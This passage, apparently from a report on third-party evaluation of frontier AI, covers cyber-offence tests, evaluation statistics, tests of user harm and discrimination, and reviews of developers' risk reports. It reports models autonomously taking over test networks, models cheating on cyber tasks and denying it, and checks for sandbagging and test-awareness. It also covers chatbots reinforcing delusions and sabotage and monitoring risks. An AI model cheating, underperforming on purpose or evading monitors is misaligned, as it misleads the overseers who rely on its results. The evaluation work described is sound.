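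The institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard security practices, and nobody planted a route for the model to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

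The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though more computing or different prompts might have helped. The two Astra models formed and tested theories about the network and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

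The institute compared the result with OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. One criterion is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra in the "Critical" category.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's limits. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice in a real company. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker had already got partway in. The models' safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

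These limits are serious, but most of them affect how far the result applies to real companies. They hardly weaken the finding that the models can navigate a network with good basic security on their own. The institute considers the result a lower bound on the models' abilities.

### Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

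| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The overall increase is therefore more reliable than any statement about which level a model has reached.

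Perhaps the best evidence is that the model discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities along the way, which it can't have memorised from its training data. One was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but that result needs a large qualification because Irregular had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past.

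Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The AI Security Institute saw the same model take over a hardened network, but the two evaluators use "hardened" differently. The Institute's target, Zero Energy, is a company network with good standard security, while Irregular's elite challenges are the most difficult targets among real products. Anyone who compares evaluations needs to check what the evaluators attacked as well as what they concluded.

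### How many runs are enough

Suppose Kestrel gives Larch Lite 300 ordinary software jobs to see whether it ever breaks into a system outside its instructions, and it never does. The true rate could still be above zero. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* on each job, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so Kestrel can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

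A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model used a million times a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, Kestrel would need about three million runs without a failure. No outside evaluator can do that many runs when each task takes hours, so developers also need to monitor the model for rare failures after release.

The same reasoning works for successes. From 12 successes in 12 runs, the AI Security Institute can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. A dozen runs can therefore be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, even when hundreds would be too few to rule one out.

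Comparisons need more data. Suppose one version of a model succeeds 20% of the time and another 30%. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% "power") and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Small samples are a big problem for biology studies, where each "run" is a person. If each group has 30 novices and 20% succeed without the model, the study is likely to detect the model's help only if that help raises the success rate above 50%. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a large effect.

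Small samples can also exaggerate a change. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The institute had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

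Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than they seem to, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Kestrel has 40 tasks and makes ten attempts at each, for a total of 400 attempts with every set-up. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, those 400 attempts are only as informative as 400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73, independent ones. Even unlimited attempts at those 40 tasks would be no more informative than 80 independent ones. Kestrel would learn more about Larch Lite's general hacking ability by adding tasks than by adding attempts. When it compares two models, it should give both the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

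### How a test goes wrong

| Problem | Effect on the score | How evaluators notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The score keeps rising with a larger budget or a better harness |
| Refusals | Too low | Transcripts show that the model declined; a helpful-only version succeeds |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | A competent person can't solve the task either |
| Leaked test items | Too high | The model reproduces details before working them out, or does much worse on new tasks |
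| Cheating | Too high | Transcripts show a shortcut |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The model does worse when a high score would have consequences for it |

Most of these checks involve reading transcripts, and the problem would not be visible from a score alone. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people read the successful attempts and removed those that relied on shortcuts.

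Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Automatic scoring counts a refusal as a failure. Suppose Larch Lite solves 12 of Kestrel's 40 tasks and refuses another 20. Larch Lite's score is 30%, but it solved 60% of the 20 tasks it attempted. Neither figure is a good estimate of its ability, since the tasks it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. Kestrel should report the number of refusals and rerun the refused tasks on the helpful-only version of the model.

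Public tests are especially vulnerable to leaks. A model may have been trained on the answers, or an agent with a web browser may look them up during the test. New, private tasks are the best protection. Some test designers also put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers do so.

### Models that recognise a test

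Apollo Research wants white-box access because models may recognise that they are being tested. This affects some conclusions much more than others. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability if it might have failed on purpose. Good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

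Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately answer badly when led to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 got every question right on two sets and scored 99.6% on a third task. However, in 52% of cases its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in comparison cases without that set-up.

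The scores are some evidence that GPT-5.5 does not deliberately underperform. They would be stronger evidence if the model had not suspected a test, since it may have answered well because it recognised what Apollo Research was looking for. The 0% in the comparison cases suggests that something about the set-up revealed that it was a test. Evaluators can try to fix this with more realistic scenarios. A month after OpenAI published those figures, METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment.

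Written reasoning probably reveals only some of this suspicion, as Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview suggested. Evaluators can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. With any claim about how Larch Lite behaves, Kestrel should report how often the model appeared to suspect a test and whether it behaved differently in those runs. If it nearly always suspected one, Kestrel has learned how Larch Lite behaves in tests but little about how it behaves elsewhere.

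## Testing for harm to users, rights and democracy

Kestrel could test Larch Lite's hacking on an imitation network because what counts as a break-in doesn't depend on who owns the computers. Harm to users and their rights depends much more on who the user is and where they are. A chatbot that agrees with an anxious user's fears may comfort one person but worsen another's paranoia. An answer about which document to bring to a polling station can be correct in one region but wrong in the next, where a person who relies on it could lose their vote.

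This kind of harm can also build up over weeks of conversations in which no single reply looks alarming. Evaluators often have no agreed threshold to test against, such as a limit on how far a chatbot may shift its users' political opinions. They have therefore borrowed methods from psychiatry, employment research, political science and journalism.

### Where the Code of Practice puts these risks

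Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks every signatory must assess that belongs in this section. Samwald and colleagues define it as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. They emphasise long conversations and influence that people can't detect. A campaign that used chatbots to turn voters against a candidate would fit this definition, but a chatbot that encouraged one lonely user's delusions probably would not, because nobody is targeting a population.

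The Code lists public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes only as examples for signatories to consider. A systemic risk must also be specific to the most capable models. A developer could argue that discrimination and the mishandling of users in crisis don't meet this test, because small, old models discriminate too and older chatbots have often handled such users worse than new ones. Under the Code, however, signatories are to resolve doubts in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code also names discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation as possible sources of systemic risk. But a developer that accepts the narrow reading has no commitment to bring in outside evaluators for these risks.

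### Users' mental health

Evaluators can't ethically test a chatbot on suicidal people, so they simulate the users. One AI model plays a user, following a written description of the user's personality and problem. The chatbot under test replies, and another model, the automated judge, scores the conversation.

Transluce published the largest study of this kind in August 2026, under the evaluators' standard AEF-1. It simulated 157 users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, many of them designed as difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. The judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

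According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic by scanning real chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. An outsider with a customer account could not have learned these patterns, though Transluce had to trust the companies' summaries.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide. The remaining failures tended to occur when a user presented the problem as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that was evidently about the user's own death. A model might recommend a crisis line but still write the note.

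These percentages do not measure how often real users come to harm. The simulated users were harder cases than most people, and nobody measured what happened to anyone after a conversation. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each (a million messages over 50,000 conversations), which is too short to show what months of daily use would do. Transluce could test the oldest models only through the developer interface (API), because the companies had already removed them from their consumer apps.

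Most evaluators test models through the API, which most customers don't use. Transluce compared current models in the API and the apps and found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, the apps were not generally safer. Behaviour in the API can also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT handles delusional conversations, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Evaluators should therefore record the date of each test as well as the name of the model.

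A test that scores single replies would miss much of the concerning behaviour that develops over a conversation, even a short one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. It was worst when a response that would normally be kind reinforced the user's particular problem.

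Scores in the study also depend heavily on who does the scoring. When 27 clinicians rated the chatbots' replies, the correlation between two clinicians rating the same reply was only 0.41. The correlation between the automated judge and a clinician was slightly higher, at 0.49, so the judge is about as good as a second clinician, but neither is reliable on a single reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02 on a scale where 10 is clearly harmful, when Anthropic models played the user and the judge. With an OpenAI model in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. That was still better than its rivals' scores in the original test, so the ranking seems more robust than the scores.

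*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on another study, which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Transluce found that referrals had become much more common. These findings can both be true if referrals were rare to begin with.

### Discrimination

To test for discrimination, evaluators can give a model two versions of the same case that differ only in a name or another sign of a person's group. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs. The CVs with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

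In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put 120 first names on more than 500 real CVs and had three open AI models match them to more than 500 job descriptions, making over three million comparisons. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. However, the models were built to search and rank text, and employers use such models differently from chatbots.

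A year later Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite pattern in chatbots. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. An instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove the bias in simpler tests. The direction of a bias can evidently depend on the model and the set-up, so a paired test should copy the prompt that employers will use.

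Suppose an employer wants Larch Lite to choose which applicants to interview. A university group takes 500 applications and gives each to the model twice, once with a name common among the ethnic majority and once with a name common among a minority. The counts are invented.

| | Minority name: interview | Minority name: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority name: interview | 190 | 45 | 235 |
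| Majority name: reject | 25 | 240 | 265 |
| Total | 215 | 285 | 500 |

With a majority name, 235 of 500 applications get an interview, or 47%. With a minority name, 215 do, or 43%. The difference is four percentage points, and it comes entirely from the 70 applications on which the model changed its mind:

difference = (45 − 25) ÷ 500 = 0.04

standard error = √(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.0166

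95% confidence interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0166, or about 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the group had treated the two sets of applications as unrelated samples, the interval would have run from −2.2 to 10.2 points, and the group might have reported no clear difference. Pairing the applications removes the variation that comes from some applicants being stronger than others.

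The group can only say that minority names led to a net loss of 20 interviews, not that 45 minority applicants lost an interview because of their names. Larch Lite's decisions are partly random, so some might have changed if the model had been run again with the same name. The 25 changes in the other direction give an idea of how large this effect could be.

Whether a four-point gap is too large depends on which rule applies. Under a rule of thumb in American employment regulation, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 43 ÷ 47, or 91%, so Larch Lite would pass. EU law has no such margin for direct discrimination, which occurs whenever someone is treated less favourably because of ethnic origin. If the same model assessed 100,000 minority applicants, the gap would mean about 4,000 fewer interviews.

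Paired tests can be hard to interpret because a name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity. If the group used only five minority names, one unusual name could produce most of the gap. A group that compares 20 minorities should expect about one "significant" result by chance even if the model is fair. Paired tests also work badly for characteristics that affect the whole application, such as a disability that explains a long break between jobs.

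### Political persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study on real people. Researchers ask participants for their opinion, randomly assign each to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a neutral conversation, and then ask again.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far conversations with 19 models shifted the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the AI Security Institute. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. After one conversation with GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

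The team also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In one technique, a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took about a thirteenth of the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its developer would probably have had no duty to test it. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that someone with only a laptop could do the same.

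Skilled humans do not match these results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The AI seems to win by supplying more information faster, so its advantage might not hold in spoken conversation.

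This is a fairer comparison than the one in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Chatbots also beat human advocates there (0.203 scale points to 0.135), but the humans appeared in 30- to 60-second videos and couldn't answer objections.

A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, people who talked to the AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach won the fewest. An evaluation that measures only opinions could therefore misjudge which models or techniques are most likely to get people to act. The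 evidence that the two effects are unrelated is limited, because the first experiment compared only 15 conditions and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

All these participants were paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

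After five weeks, only a third of that group had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. The stealthy version shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealthy version would make a difference of one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would make a difference of 21 points.

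Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This seems right for a company that secretly steers its users, which matters because the Code stresses influence that people can't detect. But the experiment covered one obscure issue, and the chatbot raised it at most once in a relevant session. A tiny shift could also decide a close election if it affected hundreds of millions of users. An evaluator should present a survey experiment as evidence of how a model can influence someone who is listening, then estimate separately how many people would listen.

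### News and elections

People do listen when they have asked the question, and the main concern is then whether the answer is right. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

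The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the chatbots' answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Using local journalists in many languages was a strength, because an automated judge might not notice that an answer named a former minister as the current one. But the journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and have an interest in how chatbots credit their work. The study also did not compare the answers with what people would have learned from a search engine, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested.

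Wrong answers about voting can do more direct damage. In 2023 the civil society groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of the answers. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to voters' questions, and the raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. One answer wrongly stated that a mostly Black ZIP code in Philadelphia had no voting precinct. Meta objected that the testers had used the developer version of its model instead of its public product. That was a fair criticism of the percentages, but other companies build public products on the developer version.

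A chatbot's answers can be unfair as a set even if each one is accurate. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. It gave them the views of invented voters, each based on one party's positions. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases, and some parties almost never came first even when the invented voter agreed with them completely. Checking each factual claim would not have revealed this pattern. The authority had to test many voters with known views, much as a paired test needs many applicants.

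### Who is competent to judge

A good programmer can build all of these tests but may ask the wrong questions without knowing, as clinicians do, which details change the right answer. Clinicians wrote scenarios for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots respond to troubled adolescents, that specified what the chatbot needed to notice and what support the teenager had. They then refined the safety criteria over 11 rounds of discussion and scoring.

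Clinicians also agree more when the question is precise. In a study led by Bentley, of the mental-health company Spring Health, clinicians using detailed criteria for suicide risk reached an agreement of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for general concern about a reply in the other study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different statistics, but a commissioner should probably pay for detailed criteria before paying for more raters.

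Developers recruit clinicians too. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, made with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Outside evaluators can use it but should add their own cases, because OpenAI chose what the test covers and trains some of the models it will be used to evaluate.

Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination and enforce equality law, are well placed to judge whether a model discriminates. They know which differences in treatment the law considers justified, and they see complaints that a laboratory would be unlikely to think of. The AI Act will let bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk systems, and ask for a technical test if the documents aren't enough. Like conformity assessment, these powers don't cover the general-purpose model on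 which such a system is built.

Election observers already measure how broadcasters divide their coverage between parties, and they know which false statements keep people from voting. They could choose the questions for a chatbot test and check the answers against local rules, while engineers run the test.

People in the affected groups often notice harms that professionals overlook. A disabled applicant might point out that the model penalises gaps in a CV, which a test that changes only names would miss. The Code encourages developers to involve "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but its examples of a qualified evaluator are all professional or academic. A practical arrangement is to pay such people to help choose the cases and criteria, and leave the statistics to others.

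### Whether rights can be scored

Some critics think evaluators should not express rights as test scores. A right belongs to each person, and an applicant whom Larch Lite rejects because of her name gains nothing from learning that the average gap is only four points. She deserves a reason and a way to challenge the decision. Rights also conflict. A chatbot that refused to write any fiction about suicide would do better on one of Transluce's exploratory behaviours, but would also turn away novelists and people who write about their own recovery. Evaluators cannot use a score to decide how to weigh these writers' freedom against the danger to someone in crisis. Worse, a good score may become an excuse to ignore complaints.

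The opposing view is that companies and regulators ignore what nobody measures. Evaluators already give social harms much less attention than weapons or hacking. Some violations can also be detected only by comparing many cases. Each applicant Larch Lite rejected sees only their own rejection, which might have had a good reason. Only someone who compares hundreds of pairs can show that names made a difference.

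The second argument is a good reason to test, but given the first, a pass shouldn't be treated as permission. A bad result on a paired test is strong evidence that something is wrong and gives the developer a specific fault to fix. A good result covers only the groups, names and jobs in the test, so employers still need to monitor real decisions and hear appeals. The evaluator should also report results for each right separately. Even if Larch Lite answers election questions well, that doesn't offset four lost interviews in every hundred, which a combined "rights score" would hide.

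## Reviewing a company's own risk assessment and its incidents

Kestrel's tests can show that Larch Lite is able to take over a small company's network, but not whether the developer's staff already run the model with permission to change the developer's software, how easily a thief could copy its weights, or whether anyone reads the alerts from the system that monitors it. The danger also depends on who decides to release a model and what happens when the safety team objects. An outside reviewer therefore has to examine the company as well as the model, usually starting with the developer's own risk report.

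A test result can be correct and still give the wrong idea of how dangerous a company's work is. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- Evaluators test the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, such as an unreleased model that staff use with broader permissions.
- The company changes something around the model after the test, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter.
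- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that works for hours with many tools.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe in a company that controls it well.

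### Working through a risk report

A risk report contains a series of claims that lead to a conclusion about the danger, and the reviewer has to find out which claims hold. In an invented example, Larch Lite's developer has written a report about its own use of the model and concluded that Larch Lite is very unlikely to break into a computer system without the company noticing and stopping it.

| Developer's claim | Developer's evidence | What the reviewer finds |
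|---|---|---|
| Larch Lite doesn't attempt break-ins on its own | No attempts in 300 test jobs | The true rate could be as high as 1% |
| Monitoring detects any attempt | The monitor caught 49 of 50 staged attempts | The monitor covers only 80% of the model's sessions |
| Security staff respond within an hour | A written procedure | Alerts on Saturday wait until Monday |
| (No claim about contractors) | None | Thirty contractors can also run the model |

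The reviewer first lists the claims and works out how the conclusion depends on them. If the first claim were certain, the others would hardly matter, because there would be no break-ins to detect. But 300 jobs without a break-in can't rule out a break-in rate of 1%, so the developer's conclusion also depends on the monitoring and the security staff.

Next, the reviewer looks for the evidence behind each claim and records whether they checked it by repeating a test, reading the original records or taking the company's word. The monitor scored 49 out of 50, or 98%, but it covers only 80% of sessions. If break-in attempts are equally likely in every session, the company would catch about 78% of them (0.98 × 0.8) and miss more than one in five, rather than one in 50.

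Missing claims are harder to find because nothing in the report points to them. A reviewer can list the routes to harm before opening the report, then check whether the report covers each one. A reviewer who had asked in advance who could run Larch Lite would notice that the developer never mentions the contractors.

Interviews are most useful once the reviewer has read the documents and knows what to ask. People are likely to say yes to "Is the monitoring effective?", so it is better to ask people in different jobs what happened after the last serious alert and compare their answers with the log. In this case, an engineer explains that nobody is on duty at weekends, which is when Kestrel's imagined criminal would leave the model running.

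Finally, the reviewer gives separate verdicts on the evidence and the conclusion, because the two verdicts can differ. The developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion about Larch Lite, but the reviewer might still think the risk is low for another reason, which they should then state. METR follows roughly this approach. It judges whether the developer has given enough evidence for each major claim and whether the reasoning is sound, and it recommends ways to reduce the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states what METR did not examine, including whether Anthropic was right to leave some evidence out of its report.

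A reviewer who only checks a company's claims lets the company choose the subject. For loss of control, METR therefore proposes three questions that an outsider should ask about any frontier developer:

- What do the company's own incidents show about its agents, and could training have hidden signs of something worse?
- Could agents inside the company do serious harm without anyone catching them?
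- How much is automation speeding up the growth of the company's AI abilities?

Apollo Research also designs its embedded evaluations around claims. This suits an evaluator who works inside the company, because they can ask for another experiment or more logs when the evidence for a claim is weak. A reviewer of a finished report can often only note the weakness.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

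| Level | Length | What the auditor checks | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, by querying several versions of it, plus some documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements, including that staff follow its written policies | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
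| 2: moderate | Months at least | A sample of the company's tests, which the auditor reruns; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments; whether customers get the model the auditor tested | That the parts outside the sample are similar, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring of training and computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
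| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware, logs and buildings, using several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers didn't foresee | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Kestrel's $590,000 evaluation would be at about this level. A level 1 auditor would probably read the developer's one-hour response procedure and accept it, while a level 2 auditor would ask for the alert log and discover the problem with weekends.

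Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but they aren't designed to catch fraud. An auditor who relied on documents would have passed PIP's breast implants, because the design file described the right silicone. AI evaluators have also relied on developers' statements. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, for example, drew partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a method that METR (2025) described in a progress report.

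Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. Level 4 is meant for extreme uses, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. The dates for both levels assume large investments starting soon after the paper appeared, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

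The levels are useful for writing a contract because they make the company and the auditor agree on what the auditor will take on trust. But most of the requirements concern time and access, and an auditor with plenty of both can still ask poor questions. Anyone reading a "level 2" audit also needs to know which parts of the company the auditor sampled and who chose them.

### Checking whether a company keeps its own rules

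A narrower kind of review checks only whether a company has followed its safety framework, the document in which it sets its danger thresholds and promises what it will do when it reaches them. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and co-authors expect such reviews to make companies keep their promises more often and to give outsiders and the companies' own boards a reason to believe that they do. The drawbacks they list are security risks, cost and damage to companies' reputations, but they think practices from other industries could partly reduce these.

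"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" covers six practical questions: who does the review, what information the reviewer uses, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to do the review. It suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each, so a company can start modestly on one question and go further on another.

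Much of the work resembles checking records. If a framework requires the head of security to approve each release, the reviewer asks for the approval and checks that it predates the launch. Other promises take expert judgement to check. A framework might require extra precautions once a model can "substantially" help a novice make a weapon, and the reviewer has to decide what the test results mean to tell whether the company has complied. The Illinois audits are compliance reviews of this kind and will face the same difficulty.

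A compliance review is easier to do consistently than a review of a risk report because the company has already written the standard, though that standard may be lax. If the company's framework is vague, there is little to comply with, so a commissioner who can afford only one review should probably choose the review of the risk report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers have had the most practice with Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk,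 but admitted that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed another Anthropic report from February. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey revealed little about the risk because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and their wording could affect the answers. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed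 that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also identified a missing claim. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI took over research completely, but had not addressed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. A reviewer should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is right and whether the company has proved it, because someone who read only that METR "agreed" would not learn that Anthropic had failed to prove its case.

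Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR published both reviews and advised people to read the first, which assessed Anthropic's original report. If METR had published only the second, the public could not have seen how good Anthropic's reasoning was before METR corrected it.

In its exercise on rogue deployments, which ran from February to March 2026, METR wrote the risk assessment itself, so it could choose the question and apply it to all four companies. It also used the companies' past incidents as evidence, and its report documents dozens of them, according to The Decoder. Incidents are valuable evidence about a model's tendencies because they show what an agent did outside a designed test.

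In August Anthropic published a new risk report, which is 186 pages long according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, so its agreement that catastrophic risk was low doesn't cover what Anthropic wrote about other dangers.

### The November assessment of Anthropic's research

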